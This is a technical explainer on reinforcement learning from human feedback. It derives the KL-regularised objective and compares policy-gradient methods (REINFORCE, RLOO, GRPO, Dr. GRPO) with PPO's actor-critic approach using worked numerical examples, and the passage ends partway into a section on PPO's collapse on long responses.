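# Policy learning, value-based learning, actor-critic methods and Nash learning as foundations for reinforcement learning from human feedback

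## What problem do all four families solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. The method suits tasks where people easily recognise good work but cannot write down a formula for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a formula, called a reward function, which scores each piece of behaviour so that the system can learn to raise its score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a system can score highly on a badly chosen reward function while doing something nobody wanted. People also find it hard to assign numerical rewards consistently, and easier to compare two things.

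Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and early work applied it to control tasks and video games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). It became famous with ChatGPT, whose launch announcement credited RLHF. The method is now one part of post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

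Policy learning, value-based learning, actor-critic methods and Nash learning all aim to train a model whose responses people prefer. In RLHF, they usually keep that model close to the one training started from. The first three also share a precise mathematical objective, which Nash learning changes.

### From comparisons to a score

Lambert describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example questions and answers, so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing the text. They then collect comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. Finally, they have the language model respond to a set of prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise its scores. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely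 followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a comparison. The prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a courteous apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. A labeller marks the courteous one as better. The data record which response the labeller preferred but not by how much, so the scores have to come from somewhere else.

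They come from an assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues show that this formula can arise from random errors in judgment. Suppose the person judging perceives each response's true score plus a random error, and picks the response that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula above gives the exact chance of picking y₁.

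The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a real score, and that a labeller who picks the lower-scoring response has read the scores noisily. This is a strong claim about people because scores can always be ranked, which rules out a person who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. That possibility matters for Nash learning. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that often works well, and defending the model requires little more than that.

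Fitting the reward model is then a matter of maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. For each comparison, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. The loss drops to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. In practice, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. Lambert notes that they usually train the reward model for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

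The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Zeng and colleagues observe that, as a result, no unique reward function fits the data best until someone fixes the score of one reference response. This ambiguity is harmless because adding such constants doesn't change the policy that training aims for either.

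### The objective and its exact solution

Standard RLHF trains the language model to write responses that score highly, but its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. It includes this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a hard push towards a single score could damage abilities the language model already has.

Two terms are needed here. The policy, written π, is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model, usually a copy of the language model from just before RLHF. For a prompt x, training seeks the policy that maximises

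J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses y sampled from π. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), summed over all responses y

For a single response, the logarithm measures how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference policy, and the divergence averages this over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a penalty on movement away from the reference.

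The same objective covers training with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, replaces the reward model. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the two kinds of training differ only in the source of r. That is true of the textbook objective, but Lambert says many developers of reasoning models now turn off the KL penalty, so the penalty is more typical of preference training than of reinforcement learning on language models in general.

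Unusually for an optimisation problem of this size, one can write the answer down. The best policy is

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof. Take the logarithm of the formula for π⋆ and rearrange it to isolate the reward:

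r(x, y) = β log π⋆(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x)

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel against those in the KL penalty, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique maximiser. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from π⋆. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same task as moving the policy towards one fixed target distribution.

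*EXACT* (2026) derives the formula another way, using a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint (here, that probabilities sum to one). The derivation shows that, at the optimum, r(x, y) − β log(π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) has the same value for every response. High-reward responses have become just likely enough for the penalty to cancel their extra reward, so shifting a little probability from one response to another would not improve the objective.

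Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the formula's fraction by the same factor, so the optimal policy doesn't change. This is why it does no harm that the Bradley-Terry model leaves the constant undetermined. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce. When β is very large, the optimal policy is almost the same as the reference policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* interprets the formula as a generalised form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

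A learning algorithm is still needed, even though the answer is known, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of 100-token sequences has more than 500 digits, which is far too many sequences to sum over. The formula also doesn't give the neural network settings that would produce these probabilities. Training methods therefore approximate the optimum from samples, apart from some, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), that use the formula to avoid a separate reward model.

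### A two-token example

Suppose a response to some prompt has exactly two tokens, where the first is a or b and the second is c or d. There are only four possible responses, so the sum is easy to compute. The reference policy chooses each token with probability one half, and β is 1. The rewards are 2 for ac, 0 for ad, and 1 for both bc and bd.

Starting with a is risky because it leads to either the best response or the worst, while starting with b is safe because both responses score the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with these hidden scores would choose ac over ad 88% of the time and ac over bc 73% of the time, and would split evenly between bc and bd.

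Multiplying the exponential of each reward by the reference probability of 0.25 gives terms that sum to Z = 0.25 × (7.389 + 1 + 2.718 + 2.718) = 3.456. Dividing each term by Z gives the optimal policy, shown in the last column below.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 2 | 0.25 | 7.389 | 0.534 |
| ad | 0 | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.072 |
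| bc | 1 | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.197 |
| bd | 1 | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.197 |

The optimal policy gives the best response, ac, a little over half the probability. Its average reward is 1.462 and its divergence from the uniform reference policy is 0.222, so its objective is 1.240, which matches log Z as the proof requires. A policy that always wrote ac would earn the maximum reward of 2, but its divergence would be log 4, or 1.386, so its objective would be only 0.614. The untrained reference policy does better than that, with an average reward of 1 and no penalty.

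The optimal probability of ac depends strongly on β. At β = 5 it is 0.302, barely above its starting value. At β = 0.5 it is 0.776, and at β = 0.1 it exceeds 0.999.

### One action or a chain of tokens

The calculation above treats a response as a single object with one probability. Language models generate responses one token at a time, and RLHF papers switch between these two descriptions, sometimes within a page.

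If the whole response counts as one action, RLHF is a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where each pull brings one payout and then the game starts over. The prompt is the context, the response is the pull, and its score is the payout. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this framing appealing because the learner has no environment to explore, which permits simpler training methods.

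The alternative is to treat each token as an action in a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices. For language models, Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. Appending that token produces the next state, so the transition involves no chance. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits the token that ends the response, when the reward is the score for the entire response. Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, but RLHF does not because, according to Lambert, the score belongs to the complete response, so shrinking the contribution of early tokens would be arbitrary.

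The two descriptions agree on how good a policy is. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio in the KL penalty is a sum with one term per token, and the reward at the end is the same in both. The descriptions differ in credit assignment, because when a 300-token response scores well, a bandit method has no information about which of the 300 token choices were responsible.

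*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) makes a stronger criticism: because a policy in the bandit view maps a prompt to a distribution over sentences, it misses the token-by-token nature of language models. This seems overstated, since the network in a bandit formulation still writes token by token. But the criticism is fair when applied to the feedback, and *DPO Meets PPO* responds by defining rewards for individual tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe that developers typically combine the two approaches. They learn the reward from comparisons of whole responses, as in a bandit problem, and then estimate values and optimise token by token. The paper calls this a contradiction, but the two parts are consistent if the whole score is placed on the last token.

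The token-level view allows three definitions on which most of the later methods depend. Each belongs to a particular policy π.

- The state value V(s) is the total reward to expect from a partial response s onward if π writes the rest.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after adding token a to s and letting π continue from there.
- The advantage A(s, a) is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better token a is than what π would achieve on average from the same point.

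The state value V is the average of the action value Q over the possible next tokens, weighted by the policy's probability of picking each one, so the advantages at any point average to zero under the same weights. In text generation, adding a given token has only one possible outcome and brings no reward before the end, so Q for an intermediate token equals V for the longer text it produces.

In the two-token example, the uniform reference policy is equally likely to produce ac or ad after a, so V is 1. V is also 1 after b and at the start, so either first token has an advantage of zero. After a, token c has Q = 2 and an advantage of +1, while d has Q = 0 and an advantage of −1. After b, c and d both have an advantage of zero. Scoring whole responses would instead give ac an advantage of +1 over the average response and apply it to both tokens, even though choosing a does not raise the expected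 reward under this policy.

The values change when the policy changes. The optimal policy follows a with c 88% of the time, which raises V after a to 1.76, while V after b stays at 1. Starting with a is now worth the risk, so the optimal policy does so 61% of the time.

These figures count reward alone, but papers differ on whether to do so. Lambert explains that in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, the value estimate usually predicts reward minus KL penalties. Rafailov and colleagues make the reference policy's log-probability part of each token's reward. Values of V and Q from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model and scores.

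A state value is also easy to confuse with a reward model's score, since modified language models produce both numbers. The reward model rates a finished response, regardless of which policy wrote it. V estimates the reward that an unfinished response will receive if the current policy completes it, so the estimate must be updated as that policy trains.

### Four names and two choices

Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the policy, use their scores to estimate which change to its parameters would raise the objective, and take a small step in that direction. Value-based methods estimate the action values of the best policy and derive the policy from them, in the simplest case by always choosing the token with the highest action value. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of value (the critic), and use the critic to judge the tokens the actor chose.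 Nash learning uses a preference model, which takes two responses and gives the probability that a person prefers the first, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time according to that model.

Policy-gradient, value-based and actor-critic methods differ in what they estimate, but the boundaries between them are loose. Kaufmann and colleagues class actor-critic methods as a kind of policy search, while Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, a publisher's summary of Lambert's chapter, presents them as a combination of policy-gradient and value-based methods. Given the same reward, the same KL penalty, a flexible enough model and unlimited computation, all of them should arrive at the same probabilities, which in the example are 0.534, 0.072, 0.197 and 0.197. Comparisons between them are therefore about noise, computation, stability and the data they can use.

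Choosing Nash learning is a separate decision about what counts as a good policy. It has no fixed score to maximise, because how well a response does depends on the responses it is compared with. It also doesn't specify how to update a neural network, so finding a Nash policy still requires policy gradients or another optimiser. A single training run can therefore use both Nash learning and an actor-critic method, so the two aren't alternatives in the way that policy gradients and actor-critic methods are.

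The phrase "policy learning" is also ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues use it as the heading for everything that happens after the reward model is ready. The chapter of that name in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues is just as broad, covering PPO, DPO and deep Q-networks, which are a value-based method. In this usage, value-based learning is a kind of policy learning, so it makes no sense to treat them as separate categories. From here on, the phrase means only methods that adjust the policy's probabilities directly, without first working out action values and deriving the policy from them.

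## How do policy-gradient methods learn without estimating values?

Policy-gradient methods improve the current policy in small steps, using the scores of its own responses, rather than computing the optimal policy from its formula. The basic version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and needs only samples, scores and the ability to differentiate the policy's log-probabilities.

### The REINFORCE gradient

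Let R(x, y) be a response's reward after subtracting its share of the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The objective J is the average of R over the policy's responses, or the sum of π(y|x) · R(x, y) over every possible response y. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of J is the sum of R(x, y) · ∇π(y|x). This sum has far too many terms to compute, and in this form it can't be estimated by averaging over sampled responses, because the terms are no longer weighted by π(y|x).

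The log-derivative trick puts the weight back. The derivative of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and therefore

∇J = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

R also contains log π, but differentiating that part adds only a multiple of E[∇log π], which is zero for the reason given below.

The algorithm samples a response, finds the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward R. It never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a reward model, a test suite or a person. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so R multiplies every token's gradient equally.

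### Why a baseline is free

If all the rewards are positive, REINFORCE raises the probability of everything it samples, and good responses gain on bad ones only because they get a harder push. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward fixes this without changing the average gradient:

E[b · ∇log π] = b · Σ π · ∇log π = b · Σ ∇π = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always sum to one, so their total cannot change. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof token by token. The baseline may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not on the token being evaluated.

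The two-token example shows how much a baseline can help. The parameter is the log-odds of starting with a, and the policy starts as the uniform reference policy, where the KL penalty is zero. The true gradient is zero because a and b lead to the same average reward, but a single sample gives an estimate of +1 for ac, 0 for ad and −0.5 for bc or bd, with a variance of 0.375. Subtracting a baseline of 1, the average reward, changes the estimates to +0.5 for ac, −0.5 for ad and 0 for bc or bd, and reduces the variance to 0.125. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change any preferences, but it raises the variance to 9.125 if there is no baseline. With the new average reward as the baseline, the variance stays at 0.125.

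One baseline that takes little compute is the moving average of all rewards so far in training. It has a weakness when the rewards come from comparisons. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that comparisons do not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. The moving average combines rewards across prompts, so part of it may be an arbitrary offset. Rewards for other responses to the same prompt make a better baseline.

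### Responses as each other's baseline

Suppose the policy writes G responses to one prompt. Three popular methods turn their rewards into advantages as follows:

- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO): Aᵢ = Rᵢ − the mean of the other G − 1 rewards
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO): Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the mean of all G rewards) / their standard deviation
- GRPO done right (Dr. GRPO): Aᵢ = Rᵢ − the mean of all G rewards

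Each method multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's advantage and averages the results over the group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematics model, introduced GRPO, and Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO as a correction to it.

RLOO excludes a response's own reward from its baseline, so the proof above applies directly. Dr. GRPO includes that reward, but its advantage is always the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, so their updates point in the same direction and differ only in step size.

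Sampling each response in the two-token example once gives these advantages, using the population standard deviation of 0.707 for GRPO:

| Response | Reward | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 2 | +1.33 | +1.00 | +1.41 |
| ad | 0 | −1.33 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| bc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared RLOO with a moving-average baseline on a summarisation task, using GPT-4 to judge the results against reference summaries. The win rate was 70.7% with the moving average, 74.2% with RLOO using two responses per prompt, and 77.9% with RLOO using four. On one dialogue task, however, RLOO's win rate fell from 47.6% with two responses to 43.7% with four.

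### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The division rescales all advantages within a group by the same factor, but that factor differs between groups, which changes what the policy learns. If the four scores in the table had been 1.01, 0.99, 1 and 1, the RLOO and Dr. GRPO advantages would shrink a hundredfold. GRPO's would still be +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so it would make the same update even though the chance of a person preferring ac to ad would drop from 88% to 50.5%.

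Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias: prompts whose rewards barely vary get extra weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its exact size for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G responses are correct, the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

Both methods then move the policy from the incorrect responses towards the correct ones, GRPO in proportion to s and Dr. GRPO in proportion to s². For a group of eight with one correct response, Dr. GRPO's update is 44% as large as for a group of eight with four correct responses, and GRPO's is 66% as large. With very large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. This function is steepest when p is near 0 or 1.

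This division is technically a bias, since it changes the objective, but it isn't necessarily harmful. In a simulated training run over 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. If a model solves a hard problem only once in eight attempts, the correct answer probably deserves extra weight, whereas a 0.02-point gap between reward model scores may be only error. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, warn that the division can overweight uninformative groups, especially when rewards are continuous. There is therefore more reason to drop it in preference training than in training with verifiable rewards.

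The original GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length. This reinforces each token more in short correct responses than in long ones, and penalizes each token less in long incorrect responses than in short ones. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO made incorrect responses much shorter.

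The effect on accuracy is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step runs of a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% in a single run of standard GRPO. This gap is no bigger than the difference between random seeds.

### One score for every token

In the table above, the advantage of *ac* raises the probability of both *a* and *c*, and the advantage of *ad* lowers the probability of both *a* and *d*. The two effects on *a* cancel out, as they should, because *a* is no better than *b* under the uniform policy.

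They cancel only because the group happened to contain each response once. If the policy draws four responses at random, about 69% of groups will change the probability of a, with increases as common as decreases. These errors average out over many groups, but until then they are noise, which can arise at every token in a response. Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance of the REINFORCE gradient that grows in proportion to response length. This bound allows the noise to grow with length but doesn't prove that it does.

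### Getting several updates from one batch

Writing long responses is slow, so developers often want more than one update from each batch. After the first update, though, the samples come from an older policy, π_old. The importance ratio corrects for this:

ρ = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

A token that the new policy would choose twice as often counts double. A few tokens with extreme ratios could then dominate an update, so PPO limits their influence by maximising, for each token,

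min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip holds the ratio inside the stated range. GRPO uses the same formula. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive. Making the token likelier raises the objective until its ratio reaches 1.2, after which the objective is flat and the gradient is zero. With a negative advantage, the push stops when the ratio has fallen to 0.8. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way: if a good token's probability has halved, its gradient stays on, so it can recover.

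On the first update every ratio is 1, so the formula gives the same gradient as REINFORCE with a baseline. Manning notes that clipping often does nothing when developers take one gradient step per batch. The *DeepSeekMath* run took one step per batch. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time in their PPO runs, and that removing it helped slightly, if anything. Clipping takes effect more often when developers reuse a batch many times, or when the machines generating responses run older weights than the machine doing the training.

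Token-level ratios are only a partial correction, because the exact weight for a response is the product of all its token ratios. If each of 300 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is nearly 20, and such weights make the gradient very noisy. The GSPO variant uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 in this example. Another variant, CISPO, caps the weights themselves so that every token still contributes a gradient.

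### Two places to put the KL penalty

The definition of R above puts the KL penalty in the reward. The alternative is to leave the reward alone and add an estimate of the divergence to the loss, which the software then differentiates directly. *DeepSeekMath* does this to keep the advantage calculation simple. Its estimate for each token is

π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

This estimate is never negative, and its average is the KL divergence. The plain log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), has the same average but can be negative for a single token.

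The two placements produce different gradients. Changing the parameters changes both the log-ratio of each response and which responses the policy generates. Differentiating a term in the loss captures only the change in the log-ratio. For the plain log-ratio, this part of the gradient averages to zero by the same proof as for a baseline, so putting the log-ratio in the loss adds noise but no penalty.

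Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with RLOO:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | Correct gradient, stable | No penalty on average, often unstable |
| GRPO's estimate | Biased gradient, collapse | Biased gradient, stable |

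GRPO's usual arrangement is stable because its gradient still pulls each token's probabilities towards the reference policy, as the gradient of the forward KL divergence does. That divergence averages over the reference policy's choices instead of the trained policy's. However, putting the plain log-ratio in the reward worked better. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain over GRPO's arrangement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on unrelated science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, for a penalty in the loss, half the squared log-ratio gives the right gradient at each token, even though it gives the wrong value for the divergence.

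Those tests used automatic checks of the final answer. The penalty probably matters more with a reward model, whose scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty because rule-based checks don't have this limit, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists its removal as part of Dr. GRPO. Developers who use Dr. GRPO for preference training therefore have good reason to restore the penalty.

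### Why the method suits preference rewards

REINFORCE was considered too noisy for training language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens at every step. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the evidence for this came from models that started out random or weak. RLHF starts from a fine-tuned model that already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so extreme gradient estimates are less likely.

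The feedback also suits these methods because the score arrives only at the end of the response, so treating the response as one action discards no intermediate rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO's group-relative advantages as a natural fit for reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. GRPO can use an estimated reward model, as it did in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments. Zeng and colleagues describe it as needing none, which reflects how people often use it.

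Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, build the comparison into the algorithm, which they call P3O. They take the policy's average reward as the baseline and use a second response to estimate it. For fresh samples, this gives

∇J = ½ · E[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · ∇(log π(y₁) − log π(y₂))]

The update makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their scores. With fresh samples, this is identical to RLOO with two responses. P3O also handles reused batches by using an importance ratio for each whole response and clipping either each response separately or the pair jointly.

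Wu and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt leaves P3O's updates unchanged. The same is true of RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, since the constant cancels when they subtract the group's mean. PPO lacks this property because its critic has to learn the constant.

On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time and to the fine-tuned starting model's 69.3% of the time. The experiments did not include RLOO, so they cannot show whether P3O's added components improve on a plain leave-one-out baseline.

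*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) changes the reward to the probability that a response beats a fixed reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 5 points above the reference wins 99.3% of the time, and one that scores 10 points above wins 99.995%. The policy therefore gains almost nothing by raising a score that is already far above the reference's.

### What the method costs

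Policy-gradient methods need fresh samples. The importance ratio allows several updates on the same batch, but it becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses, so a large archive of old responses is of little use.

Group baselines also need several responses per prompt, though they save the memory a critic would occupy. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO needs 11 responses to get 95% of the large-group gradient on a prompt the policy solves half the time, and 69 on one it solves 5% of the time. A group provides no learning signal if its responses are all correct or all wrong, which they estimate would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems.

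Exact ties are rarer with a reward model's continuous scores, but near-ties cause a similar problem. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, cites findings that policy gradients can vanish when rewards vary little. GRPO counteracts this by dividing by the rewards' standard deviation, but that amplifies the reward model's errors along with real differences. Tomihari also suggests why outputs often become less varied after RLHF. Language models represent different texts in similar ways, so rewarding a sampled token in one context tends to raise its probability in others, and the policy becomes more confident in what it already writes.

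The remaining drawback is that individual tokens don't receive their own credit. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version of GRPO in which a second kind of reward model scores each reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. This gives finer credit without a critic, but it needs judgements of single steps, and standard RLHF comparisons cover only whole responses.

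## What does the critic add in an actor-critic method?

A critic makes it possible to assign credit to each token separately. It predicts the expected reward from each point in a response, and a token's credit is positive if it raises that prediction and negative if it lowers it. Training the critic requires no extra human judgements, only the one score per response that REINFORCE and GRPO already use. PPO is the standard actor-critic method for language models.

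### One PPO step

The critic in RLHF was typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *Le Critique*). Often the policy and the critic share one network and differ only in their output layers (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*).

A step begins with the current policy writing a batch of responses, which the reward model scores. Write sₜ for the prompt plus the text before token aₜ. Each token's reward is its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score:

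rₜ = −β log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)), plus r(x, y) at the last token

The critic then predicts V(sₜ) at every token. Comparing neighbouring predictions gives the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V is set to zero after the last token. The error δₜ is positive when the estimated return after choosing a token is higher than the critic predicted before it. If the critic's predictions are exact, δₜ is the token's advantage.

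Real critics are not exact, so PPO also looks at later errors. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds them up with shrinking weights, using a number λ between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + … up to the last token

The policy update uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective. The critic update reduces the squared difference between V(sₜ) and a target, which is Aₜ plus the critic's old prediction for sₜ. Both networks usually go through several small updates before the policy generates new responses.

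### How λ trades noise against the critic's errors

In the two-token example, the uniform reference policy has no KL penalty, and V is 1 at the start, after a and after b. For the response ac, writing a leaves the prediction at 1, so its temporal-difference error is 0. Writing c gives a reward of 2, but the critic predicted 1, so its error is +1. The table gives the resulting advantages.

| Response | Second token, any λ | First token, λ = 0 | First token, λ = 0.5 | First token, λ = 1 |
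|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| ad | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| bc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0, every sample gives token a its correct advantage of zero. With λ = 1, the errors add up to the final reward minus V(sₜ), so a's estimated advantage is +1 or −1 depending on which token is sampled after it, which is the same noise that whole-response methods have.

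Now suppose the critic wrongly predicts 1.5 after a. With λ = 0, a gets +0.5 credit every time the policy writes it, and more samples don't correct the error. In general, its average credit is 0.5 × (1 − λ), so the error disappears only at λ = 1, where the critic is just a baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that setting λ below 1 biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate, but that this bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

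GAE can also be written as a weighted average of estimates. The first uses the actual response for one token and the critic's prediction for the rest, the second uses the actual response for two tokens, and so on to the end. Using a prediction in place of the observed reward is called bootstrapping. With λ = 0.95, the first estimate has a weight of 5% and the second 4.75%. The last estimate uses only observed rewards and gets the remaining weight, which is almost nothing in a long response.

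### The critic has to follow the policy

The critic estimates the value of the current policy, not the best one. Under the uniform policy, the action *a* therefore gets no credit, even though the best response begins with it.

The first updates make c more likely after a. Once its probability reaches 75%, the average reward after a is 1.5, and the average from the start is 1.25 if the policy still picks a half the time. Starting with a now earns 0.25 more than that average, and starting with b earns 0.25 less. Subtracting the KL penalty with β = 1 reduces a's advantage to about 0.18. The policy therefore first learns to follow a with c, and the resulting advantage then trains it to start with a.

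This sequence depends on the critic updating its predictions in time. If the critic still predicts 1 after a, then a receives no credit at λ = 0, and the policy does not learn to choose it more often. With λ = 1, the observed rewards would still favour a on average.

Developers often give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy so that it can keep up. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan et al., 2025) uses twice the policy's rate for this reason, and other recipes use up to ten times the policy's rate.

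Knowing the subject well is not enough to predict a particular policy's value. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, used GPT-5 to estimate the chance that an 8-billion-parameter model would finish a partial mathematics solution correctly. Its mean squared error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the model's size and average success rate. A much smaller critic trained on that model's results reached 0.051. GPT-5 can presumably judge whether a solution is on track, but V also depends on how likely this particular model is to make a mistake while finishing it.

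### Why PPO collapsed on long responses

PPO worked in RLHF but caused problems when developers used it to train models that reason at length. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. The paper attributes this to two practices carried over from RLHF.

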